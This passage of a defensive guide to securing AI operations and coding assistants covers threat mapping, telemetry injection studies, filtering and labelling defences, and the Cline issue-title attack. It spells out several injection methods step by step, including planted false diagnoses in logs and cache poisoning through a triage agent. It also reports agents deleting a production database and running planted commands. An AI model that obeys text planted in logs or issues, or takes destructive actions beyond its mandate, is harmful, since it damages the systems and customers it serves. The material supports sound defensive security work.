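| Post messages | Carrying data out, or misleading engineers | No | 3 |

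The same arithmetic can compare other measures. Hiding tickets from the assistant without requiring approvals would leave eight paths, and adding approvals would leave four unattended. The counts reflect how much there is to examine, not how much danger remains, because one path to the payment settings is more dangerous than several that end in a restart.

The count of twelve paths may also be too low, because the shop's assistant both reads and posts in chat. If it quotes a log line containing a stranger's text and rereads that message during a later outage, the text has reached it through a source the engineers counted as staff-only. Counting chat as open raises the total to sixteen paths, eight of them unattended. Assistants that keep notes between sessions have the same problem, and McKerchar advises treating every write to an assistant's memory as a security event.

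All five sources count when assessing harm without an attacker, because an outdated runbook can lead the assistant to a damaging action as easily as a planted ticket can. This gives twenty combinations of source and action, ten of them unattended.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick test for one kind of harm, data theft. An assistant is vulnerable if it has all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. GitHub's official tool server once provided all three by itself. An attacker could file an issue in a public repository, and an assistant that read the issue could copy information from private repositories into a public pull request.

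The shop's assistant also has all three. The logs and code it reads contain private data, outsiders write to three of its sources, and its chat messages can carry data out. Willison considers external communication the easiest to remove. The shop could limit the assistant to plain-text messages in one staff channel and block its other outbound traffic.

Willison makes no exception for filters that catch most attacks, a position that looks stricter after results from 2026. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test coding assistants with 720 attempts to inject instructions, using scenarios Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded against the three models that were then Anthropic's newest when they ran in auto mode, in which the product itself decides which actions to allow.

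Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and suggested an attack that might still work. The instructions for an outside package could tell the assistant to use a second package to fetch some files before running the tests. This would look like ordinary work, but the second package would steal data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but even if they were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be up to 0.4%, and a visitor to the shop could make many more attempts by leaving thousands of log lines with almost no effort. Better models make each path less likely to work, but they don't yet justify leaving paths off the map.

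The trifecta's larger weakness is that it covers only theft. Even if the shop had closed every route by which data could leave, a planted log line could still cause the assistant to restart the payment service every few minutes throughout a sale. The shop would lose a weekend's orders but no data, and its assistant would still pass the trifecta test. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges this gap and recommends a broader rule from Meta.

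### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers damage as well as theft. It concerns three properties of an assistant:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a setting or a running service.

An unsupervised assistant may have at most two of these properties within a session. A new session begins when the assistant restarts with none of the earlier text. An assistant that needs all three in one session may run only under supervision, which means human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

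The shop's assistant has all three properties. Requiring approval for rollbacks and configuration changes doesn't satisfy the rule, because an unattended restart also changes state. The shop has three ways to comply.

An organization could let the assistant keep reading every source and require approval for all changes to production. The assistant could still send plain-text messages to staff automatically, since the email assistant in Meta's example may write to trusted recipients without approval.

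An organization could instead let the assistant act alone but remove all text from outsiders. Meta describes an internal coding assistant like this, which changes production systems and reads only material filtered by author. This restriction would deprive an operations assistant of its logs and tickets, and so of most of its ability to investigate. The design might suit a narrower job, such as restarting a service when its memory use passes a limit.

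Or the shop could remove access to anything sensitive by running the assistant in a test copy of the shop's systems with invented customers. The assistant could test a repair there but couldn't fix a real outage.

Meta also accepts some design changes within a session. For example, an assistant might search the internet first and then work on internal systems, as long as a one-way switch cuts off its outside communication before it accesses them.

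Requiring approval for changes is the only practical choice for most operations teams. McKerchar argues that people want assistants to read private data, understand outside material and act, and calls the resulting exposure "the architectural cost of usefulness". The table applies both rules to five versions of the shop's assistant.

| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
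| All actions automatic, routes out open | Forbids | Forbids |
| All actions automatic, routes out closed | Permits | Forbids |
| Approval for rollbacks and configuration only, routes out closed | Permits | Forbids |
| Approval for every production change, routes out closed | Permits | Permits |
| All actions automatic, staff-written sources only | Permits | Permits |

### Damage that both rules permit

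The last version in the table passes both rules but could still take the shop offline, for example by following an old runbook and pointing the checkout at a database that no longer exists. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against an assistant's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

Even if every production change needs approval, a planted log line can lead the assistant to a false diagnosis, and an engineer who believes it may roll back a healthy update by hand. Meta classes misinformation in an assistant's answers as a lower-consequence outcome, which may be fair for an email assistant but is too mild for operations, where the diagnosis is the main thing the assistant provides. Bilal and colleagues list the accuracy of the team's understanding of its systems among the main assets to protect, and argue that in operations errors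 in that understanding often matter more than leaks. They also warn that planted documents can make an assistant refuse to continue, which can delay a repair without triggering any action.

Approval may fail. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 testers used a coding assistant, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one of its routine permission requests. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The shop should therefore mark its six approved paths as "supervised", not closed.

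Engineers could also seriously misread Meta's term "sensitive systems". Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters, so an assistant without that property can change only things that don't matter. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's definition, the rule covers the restart attack. But an engineer who takes "sensitive" to mean "confidential" would wrongly pass an assistant that can restart the payment service but can't read customer data.

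Limiting the rule to a single session creates another gap. On Monday, the shop's assistant reads a hostile log line and quotes it in a staff message, which the rule permits. On Tuesday, a new session reads only staff-written sources and restarts a service by itself, which the rule also permits. Together, the two sessions let an outsider's text reach production. Meta advises developers to break the whole chain from untrustworthy input to sensitive access to action. To do that, the shop has to track text across sessions, so the map needs to record where the assistant's output goes.

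### Checking the map against the OWASP Top 10

A standard list of risks can help the engineers find what they have missed. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of the categories to real incidents, and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example of each category. Seven of the ten categories apply directly to the shop.

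Two of these risks concern what the assistant reads. In Agent Goal Hijack, outside text replaces the assistant's task with the attacker's. This could happen on any of the twelve paths. Memory and Context Poisoning means planting text that the assistant will use later, such as the log line quoted in chat. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text still affected answers weeks later.

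Identity and Privilege Abuse covers access that an assistant has inherited or picked up by accident, such as the password in the shop's test script. Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers harm the assistant does with functions it is permitted to use. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant that deletes old records. An attacker persuades it that current records are old, and it deletes them without exceeding its permissions.

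Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities cover tool servers from outside suppliers. A tool server's replies enter the model's input just as log lines do, so the engineers should list each outside tool server as a source. Adding one to the shop's assistant would create four more paths.

Human-Agent Trust Exploitation applies to the approved paths. An attacker might plant evidence that leads an assistant to report that a change has passed every check, and a busy engineer might then approve the change. Rogue Agents covers assistants that depart from their purpose, and OWASP's example is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database. An ordinary wrong diagnosis by a single assistant fits none of the ten categories well, so a company that worked only from OWASP's list could overlook it.

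TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an assistant only as much autonomy as its task requires. If the shop's engineers find an action on the map that nobody uses, they should remove it from the assistant instead of adding an approval step.

### When to redo the map

The engineers should update the map before they make any of these changes:

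- adding a source, or letting new people write to an existing one, for example by inviting a supplier into staff chat;
- adding a tool server, or a function on an existing one;
- widening a credential, or moving the assistant to a machine that holds different files;
- loosening an approval rule;
- permitting traffic to another outside domain;
- letting the assistant keep notes between sessions;
- switching to a new model, since a stronger one may find ways round a block, as Antigravity's model did.

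McKerchar recommends treating changes to an assistant's tools, credentials and outbound rules as high-privilege actions. The assistant may propose such a change in a pull request, but only a person can approve it. If the team keeps its map in the same repository, the reviewer can reject any such request that doesn't also update the map.

This process won't catch changes that happen outside the company. In 2025, Salesforce's assistant could display images only from approved domains, but the registration of one of those domains had expired. Researchers bought that domain and used it to receive customer data, which required no change to Salesforce's settings. Bilal and colleagues add that the tools an assistant calls may change their behaviour without notice.

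The shop therefore needs scheduled reviews too. There is no established interval, but every three months is reasonable for an assistant that can change production, and every six months for one that only reads. The engineers should rebuild the lists from the live systems instead of rereading the old map. They should query each tool server for its current functions, search again for stray credentials, and check who now owns every approved domain.

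## Handling attacker-written text in logs, alerts and tickets

Operational records contain strangers' text because software logs its users' input when something fails. If a visitor asks the online shop for a page that doesn't exist, the web server logs the requested address, the browser's description of itself and the page that supposedly linked there. If a login fails, the shop logs the username. A visitor can set any of these to any text. Even well-designed software records these details because they often show engineers which input caused a failure.

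Telemetry injection plants text in logs, alerts or tickets for an assistant to read. It resembles log injection, an older attack that uses special characters to forge log entries or cut them short. Strict checks on log format can stop log injection but not telemetry injection, because the attacker's text sits in a field where visitor input belongs.

### Where the text gets in

These fields can hold long passages of text. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) reported that OpenClaw, an AI assistant that connects to email and cloud services, copied parts of incoming requests into its logs unchecked, so an outsider could insert nearly 15 KB of text, or roughly 2,500 words. Attackers can also put text in cloud providers' audit logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) points out that these logs record the names of stored files word for word, and that whoever uploads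 or requests a file chooses its name.

A hostile request can still put its text in the log after being blocked. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration by the security company Tenet in August 2026. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked Tenet's request and then logged it word for word, as its recommended settings require. An AI assistant later read the planted text while reviewing the blocked request.

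Sometimes an outsider can write a whole record. The monitoring services Datadog and Sentry collect error reports from visitors' browsers, so the web page has to contain a key for sending them. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 Sentry keys in public places. Anyone who copies a key can submit an entirely made-up error report. Outsiders can write tickets even more easily, because customers write them directly.

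### The AIOpsDoom study

The most detailed study of telemetry injection is by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They built a tool, AIOpsDoom, that automates the attack. Their attacker has no account on the target system and doesn't know which assistant or model it uses. The attack has five stages:

1. The tool explores the public website, lists every place that accepts input, and identifies the software behind it where possible.
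2. The attacker chooses a harmful change and prepares a message with two parts, a false explanation for an error and a remedy that would make the change.
3. The tool sends faulty requests with the message in every field it can alter. The resulting errors carry the message into the telemetry.
4. The burst of errors also sets off an alert, which starts the assistant. If the assistant runs on a schedule, the attacker simply waits.
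5. The assistant reads a planted record, accepts the explanation, and proposes or carries out the remedy. The attacker then exploits the weakness it has created.

Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. They used two assistant designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. Each design ran on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The three harmful remediations were adding a software source that the attacker controls, downgrading a program to a version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

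The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average. The rate was 97% for the social network, 92% for the shop and 82% for the hotel site, where only web addresses reached the telemetry and their encoding garbled the message. The shop recorded only about 6 planted entries for every 100 requests, compared with about 75 for the social network. This made little difference to the success rate because the attack can succeed when the assistant reads just one planted entry.

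The 90% success rate is the share of trials in which the assistant's final answer matched the attacker's remedy. If an assistant can only make recommendations, an engineer would still have to carry out the remedy. A judging model compared the answers with the remedy, and a hand check of 20 comparisons found no errors.

The test probably favoured the attacker in one respect, because none of the applications had a real fault and the errors the attacker caused were the main thing for the assistant to explain. During a real outage, evidence of the actual fault would compete with the planted record. But an attacker can wait until nothing else is failing, and the attack doesn't depend on an alert. Pasquini and colleagues also had the assistant inspect the system without an alert, using the design and model that had been hardest to fool, and the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

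They also replaced the false diagnosis with ten ordinary injection phrasings, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or to play a character without rules. They tried each one three times against the easiest target, with GPT-4o's external safeguards switched off. Every attempt failed, and in just over half of them the assistant identified the text as an attack.

This is probably because developers have trained models to refuse such commands. A false diagnosis supplies a cause and a remedy, which is what the task requires, so the model can accept it without abandoning the task. The assistants also made the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer reviewing the proposal by adding true details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the web server, which an outsider could hardly have known.

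### Results on models from 2026

Pasquini and colleagues first posted their results in August 2025, and the models they tested are now old. Their version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and their version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 96% against GPT-4o, so later models might do better still. Two tests from 2026 included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reached nearly opposite results.

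*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 32 attacks planted in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build output. Each model investigated each attack five times with tools for running commands, and the test software intercepted every command before it could take effect. When the instructions allowed fixes, Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command exactly as written in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 160 trials, which puts its true rate on these attacks below about 2.3%.

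Sonnet never ran the planted command, but in 19.4% of the attack trials it ran some other command that the test classed as dangerous. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have influenced it. However, Shah classified commands using simple text patterns and calls that method brittle. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a command as suspicious but still ran part of it. It removed the part that would have sent data out and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

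Even without an attacker, an assistant can cause an outage by treating an old repair as a current instruction. Some of the harmless logs were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs engineers had already made. Across all the harmless logs, Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials and Opus in 18%.

Tenet's demonstration had a very different result for Sonnet 4.6. Tenet planted text in Cloudflare's record of a blocked request, disguised as a security scanner's finding. When Tenet asked Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, to review the record, the attack worked nine times out of ten. In Tenet's version with the coding tool Cursor, the assistant changed a company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find it. That could send the company's web traffic and email to the attacker. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare connection that might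 be vulnerable to this attack.

Tenet sells protection against such attacks, and ten trials would be a small sample. Even so, nine successes in ten trials would put the true rate above about 55%, far higher than Shah's 2.3%. The gap most plausibly comes from differences in the attacks. Shah wrote a fixed set by hand and ran it on every model, whereas Tenet tailored its text to one product and one task. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet also had one AI model attack another and revise its wording after each refusal until the attack worked. A model's score on a fixed set of messages is therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist an attacker who can keep rewriting.

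Newer Anthropic models resisted every injection in the Trajectory Labs tests, which used coding scenarios. The tests don't show whether the same models would resist a false diagnosis in a log, and the two results for Sonnet 4.6 are a reason to be careful about assuming they would.

*Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026), published by another security vendor, Straiker, describes how a single failed login led an operations assistant to install ransomware on the servers of a staged coffee shop. Straiker tested one deployment, which it had set up with broad permissions and no approval step, and reported no success rate.

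### Assistants that can only advise

An assistant without permission to change anything can still harm a company by persuading its staff that nothing is wrong. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tests this for security teams, which use models to sort and summarise records of possible intrusions. The attacker wants the model to call an attack harmless, omit it from a summary, or advise that no action is necessary.

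Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Each test had 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as attempts to break into a database. They put the planted text in one field of each attack entry. Some of it forged authority, for example by posing as a note from a security administrator, and some forged structure by imitating the end of the log and the start of an analyst's verdict. They also tried direct orders to ignore instructions and text that looked encoded.

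The table shows how often the two successful methods worked under four levels of defence. At the last level, the model could only choose its answer from a short list of labels or prepared sentences.

| Defence | Forged authority: attack labelled harmless | Forged structure: summary hid or played down the attack | Forged authority: advice to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 34% |
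| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 11% |
| Marked fields and removal of suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Direct orders never made the model label an attack harmless. The extra defences in the lower rows of the table sometimes did worse than marking the fields and doing nothing else. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that limiting the model to fixed answers cannot help much against forged authority, because the model has already taken the forged note into account when it picks an answer.

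Summaries were the most vulnerable task because the model selects what to include. In the undefended test with forged structure, none of the summaries explicitly labelled the attack harmless, but 96% omitted it, softened it or concluded that no action was needed. Software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these.

An assistant that sorts the shop's alerts influences which ones a person looks at, even if it can only read. The shop should let it comment on alerts but not close them or change the severity set by the original alert rule. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any judgment that an event is harmless. The shop would also need to require that at least one cited field be one that outsiders can't write, because otherwise the assistant could cite the forged note alone.

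Advice-only assistants can also pass on a harmful remedy. Shah found that telling models not to carry out fixes reduced execution of the planted commands to below 2% for seven of the eight models, though Llama still ran them in 30% of trials. The test counted executed commands, so it doesn't show how often the models recommended the attacker's fix to the engineer. AIOpsDoom's 90% figure does measure recommendations. Few testers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's approval study, which suggests that human review is a weak safeguard against harmful recommendations.

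The percentages in the table may not hold for a current model or for real logs. Pandey and Bhujang's own results show how quickly such figures go out of date. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier published findings, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time when the model was labelling undefended entries, but the real model's rate was zero.

### Filters that look for hostile text

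The simplest defence to add is a filter that scans text before the assistant reads it. The measured recall of these filters, the share of hostile messages they catch, ranges from 0 to 94.5%, mostly because the studies differed in what the filters had to catch.

| Filter | Hostile text in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's PromptShields | False diagnoses (Pasquini and colleagues) | 0% |
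| Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 | False diagnoses (Pasquini and colleagues) | 0% |
| DataSentinel | False diagnoses (Pasquini and colleagues) | 15% |
| Microsoft's PromptShields | Commands in cloud logs (Shah) | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | Commands in cloud logs (Shah) | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Commands in cloud logs (Shah) | 1 of 32 |

Shah found that the filters recognised the same commands without the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and references to repair procedures apparently made the commands look like ordinary operational text. Amazon's filter wasn't comparable because it doesn't inspect tool results, which is how logs reach an assistant.

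*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tests a filtering proxy, a program that sits between the assistant and its model and checks what passes in each direction. A model first decides whether a log merely describes a security event or contains instructions to the reader. If it finds instructions, the proxy refuses the request. Otherwise the main model answers, and a further check looks for private data in the answer. Without the proxy, the same model recognised 25.0% of 200 hostile entries. The proxy raised this to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless lines.

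Most of the hostile entries were requests for harmful content, copied from public tests of whether models refuse such requests and pasted into log formats. They look nothing like the false but plausible explanations for server errors used in AIOpsDoom, so the 94.5% figure does not measure protection against that attack.

The proxy also raised the median call time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each harmless request needs three model calls. Google's AI Alert has a two-minute limit, which would fit about eight calls of that length in a row. Koutidis and colleagues ran everything on one Apple computer, so faster hardware would help. When they let a small model decide which requests needed the full check, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58%.

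A filter that refuses whole requests lets an outsider block the assistant by planting an obvious injection, because the filter will refuse any request that includes it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists this kind of denial among the aims of attacks through telemetry. It would be safer to remove only the suspicious record, continue the investigation, and tell the engineer what the filter removed.

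Attackers can also split a message across several log entries to evade filters that check each entry separately. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked 76.4% of the time. Messages that weren't split succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models, and up to 88.2% of the time. Combining input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attempts still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

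Filters are therefore useful mainly for alerting engineers to injection attempts, so they can look for others from the same source. A lack of detections is not evidence that the logs are clean.

### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, hides all text written by outsiders in the fields it recognises, without judging whether the text is hostile. Software can separate that text from the rest of a log entry because each kind of entry has a predictable layout.

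The company prepares AIOpsShield before the assistant goes into service:

1. A program explores the application and lists every place that accepts input. Engineers add any that it missed.
2. The program sends faulty requests to all of them, using a unique marker string as the input.
3. It searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including simple encoded versions. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can write to.
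4. For each type of record it finds, the program creates a template that separates these fields from the trusted ones. If the layout is loose, a language model writes the matching pattern and the program tests it.

During an investigation, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates before the assistant sees it. It replaces a username, for instance, with a label such as "User#12". The same input always gets the same label, so the assistant can still tell that one user caused forty errors. The original log stays unchanged for engineers.

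The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

This result is strong evidence that AIOpsShield protects the fields it found, but weak evidence that it finds them all. Its preparation stage uses the same software as AIOpsDoom to explore and send requests, so the attack was likely to reach only places that the defence had already covered. A different attacker might find an input that the software missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code. They also recommend that a person check the patterns, since a pattern that is too narrow could let unusual characters through.

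The templates can become incomplete as the software changes. If the shop's developers add an error message that quotes a delivery address, no template will cover it until someone repeats the preparation. The shop should run the marker test on every release, in a test copy without real visitors, and hold back any new record type that has no template. AIOpsShield also doesn't protect against attacks from other sources, such as a malicious tool server.

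Hiding input seems to impair diagnosis only slightly, at least for some faults. With GPT-4.1 and the Flash design, the assistant completed 18 of 36 benchmark runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. Five of the 12 tasks were too hard for the assistant in either case, so they couldn't show whether hiding input made diagnosis worse. The remaining faults were a wrong port setting and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor types.

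Hiding the text would hinder the assistant more if the input itself caused the outage. Suppose a rare character in a search term crashes the shop's search service. The assistant would see the same label before every crash and could conclude that one search term was responsible, but it couldn't see the character, so an engineer would have to open the original log. Ordinary software could restore some of the lost detail by reporting safe facts about the hidden text, such as its length and whether it contains unusual characters.

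### Separating provider-written from client-written fields

Manivannan and Alharthi propose a less drastic division for cloud audit logs. The cloud provider writes some fields, such as the requester's identity and source address. The client supplies others, including file names and the browser's user-agent string. Their design keeps both kinds of field but treats them differently.

Software that groups related events uses only the provider-written fields. If it has to compare client-written values, it compares their hashes instead of the text. The model receives the client-written text only after the software has shortened it, neutralised special characters and placed it in a region marked as data. The software neutralises special characters again in the final report, so that a planted file name can't change the report's layout.

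The engineer can still read the hostile text in the report, which matters because hiding evidence of an attack would also be a failure. This approach keeps more diagnostic detail than AIOpsShield does, but shortening a long value may remove the part that caused the fault.

The weakness is that the attacker's words still reach the model. In Pandey and Bhujang's results, marking reduced the success rate of forged authority in labelling from 68% to 15%, but that of forged structure in summaries only from 96% to 75%. Manivannan and Alharthi have built only the grouping by provider-written fields. They haven't implemented or tested the rest, which they consider necessary before anyone uses such a system in production.

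The grouping is worth adopting in any case. Without any model reading a visitor's text, conventional software can identify the service that failed, the version it was running and when the errors began. The assistant can then start from those facts.

### Choosing actions before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed in 2025, lets a model read untrusted text but keeps that text from determining which actions the system takes. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* outlines CaMeL's three parts. A privileged model writes the sequence of steps. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted data. An ordinary program carries out the steps and enforces rules about where each piece of data may go.

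Suppose one of the shop's engineers asks the assistant to find the service with the most errors and roll back its last update. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program with three steps: find the service, look up its previous version, and prepare the rollback. The quarantined model reads the logs and returns a service name. The program checks the name against the shop's list of services before using it. If an attacker has planted a recommendation in the logs to install new software, it has no effect because the program contains no installation step.

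Planted text can still corrupt the values that the quarantined model passes on. It might cause the model to name the wrong service, and the shop would then roll back a healthy one. Checking the name against the list of services wouldn't catch this, since the name is valid. Counting the errors with conventional software would be better, because then no model has to read the logs.

Planning every step in advance makes diagnosis much harder, because investigators usually decide what to look at next from what they have just found. In the Zenchef case, few people would have planned to check a permission setting on the GitHub machine. Pasquini and colleagues similarly argue that defences based on policies or expected behaviour don't carry over easily to open-ended work such as root-cause analysis.

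A company can split remediation between an assistant and a separate process. The assistant investigates freely but can't change anything. The process, which never receives the logs or the assistant's explanation, prepares the change from a few checked values, such as a service name and a version number. If the process is also limited to a fixed list of permitted actions, planted text can't introduce a new kind of action, although the assistant may still be wrong about which service to roll back.

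### Choosing a defence for each source

The shop needs different defences for different records. For its own server logs, the best choice is to replace visitors' input with labels, as AIOpsShield does, because the layouts are predictable and the assistant can diagnose most faults without the hidden text. This is harder for error reports from browsers, because anyone with the public key can write the whole record and AIOpsShield would have to hide nearly all of it. The assistant could use the number and timing of these reports but should check the server's own telemetry to confirm any fault.

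Tickets have the same problem, because the customer's description is the useful part. A quarantined model could turn each ticket into a form with fixed answer choices for which page failed, when it failed, and whether the customer saw an error, a blank page or a delay. The operations assistant would read only the form. The form would lose unusual details, such as a customer's remark that the fault appears only after changing currency, but an engineer who reads the ticket could add them to the investigation. Text in code and issues needs separate treatment, since a coding assistant often has to read it in full.

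An assistant should trust another assistant's report no more than the records it is based on. In Tenet's Sentry demonstration, Sentry's assistant, Seer, read a false error report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor acted on that finding and ran the attacker's program. If an organization connects two assistants, each finding should list its sources, and the second assistant should trust a finding based on a browser report no more than the browser report itself.

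None of these measures stops an outsider from misleading an assistant without words. Someone could request pages that never existed until the error rate triggers an alert, and the assistant might respond by restarting a healthy service. The text filters and templates would have nothing to remove. The shop's best protection is to exclude such requests from the error rate that starts an investigation, and to require evidence that real customers are having trouble before restarting anything.

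## Securing assistants in code repositories and build pipelines

A coding assistant needs the exact wording of bug reports and proposed changes, so replacing outsiders' text with labels, as AIOpsShield does for logs, would leave it with little to do. A company therefore has to protect its repositories mainly by limiting what an assistant can do after it reads hostile text. This is difficult because the pipeline that tests outsiders' code often also holds the credentials for releasing the company's own code.

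### How outsiders can start a pipeline

On GitHub, anyone with a free account can open an issue or pull request in a public repository, and many projects respond automatically. GitHub Actions, the site's build-pipeline service, runs workflows (lists of commands stored in the repository) whenever a chosen event occurs. One workflow might test each new pull request, and another might start an assistant that sorts each new issue.

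Most tests need no secrets, so GitHub's ordinary trigger is enough for them. Some jobs need more access, such as a test coverage report that downloads packages from a private store. For these, GitHub offers the pull_request_target trigger, which gives the workflow the project's access token, secrets and stored files. If the workflow downloads and runs a stranger's code, that code can use all three. GitHub (2026) calls this the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents, which are attacks that reach victims through the software they install.

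The mistake is not rare. According to The Hacker News, a penetration-testing company scanned about 30,000 high-impact repositories and found more than 300 that anyone with a free account could fully exploit. Attackers have also automated the search. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) describes hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered campaign that ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

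An assistant in the workflow makes such attacks easier. Without one, the attacker needs a flaw in a script, such as a line that runs a pull request's title as a command. If an assistant can run commands, the attacker may need only a paragraph of instructions in ordinary English.

Private repositories are safer because outsiders can't open issues in them. But outsiders' content still gets in through customer tickets that staff paste into issues and through the files in third-party packages.

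### From an issue title to Cline's release credentials

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers have celebrated 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started a second assistant, built on Claude, whenever someone opened an issue. This assistant was supposed to analyse the issue and write a first response. Adnan Khan, a security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan, showed in *Clinejection* how any GitHub user could have used it to publish fake versions of Cline:

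1. The attacker opens an issue. The workflow starts and copies the issue's title into the assistant's prompt.
2. The title poses as an error message and tells the assistant to install a helper package before continuing. The assistant has permission to run shell commands, so it can do this. Installation runs a script inside the package, which the model has no opportunity to inspect.
3. The attacker's program now controls the triage job. The job's token can't change Cline's code, but the job shares a cache (a store of downloaded packages that saves build time) with the nightly release workflow. The program fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, and then puts altered ones in their place.
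4. At about 2 a.m., the release workflow loads the altered packages. The attacker's program runs again, this time in a job that holds Cline's publishing tokens.

Khan tested the second step on a copy of the repository, and the assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package every time. The tokens in the fourth step were for nightly test releases, but they could also publish the main product. This was possible because the two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher instead of a single extension, and because Cline used the same package for both kinds of release on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code.

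Shell access was the only permission whose removal would have stopped this attack, because the assistant could not have installed the package without it. Cline's *Post-mortem* accepts this and compares the setup to giving every GitHub user shell access. Khan would also have removed the assistant's ability to write and edit files, since sorting issues requires neither.

The triage job's token could only read the code and write to issues, so a reviewer who checked only the token would have approved the workflow. A read-only token alone would not have stopped the attack, which bypassed the token's limits through the cache. Nobody had listed the cache as something the assistant could change.

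GitHub has since blocked the third step for everyone. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that workflows that outsiders can trigger can now load files from the main branch's cache but not save any there. An assistant with shell access can still steal any secrets in its own job.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. The maintainers removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing their tokens, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

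The only change in that version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, the assistant whose unchecked logs Kerkhofs reported. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. The much more widely used editor extension was not compromised because Cline had successfully replaced its marketplace tokens. Beyond that, the damage was small mostly because the intruder chose to add fairly harmless software.

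Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. Khan considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but nobody has proved that this intruder got in through an issue.

### Altered releases of other developer tools

Attackers can also compromise an assistant before a company installs it. In July 2025, an intruder added data-wiping code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with too much access. The intruder used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it.

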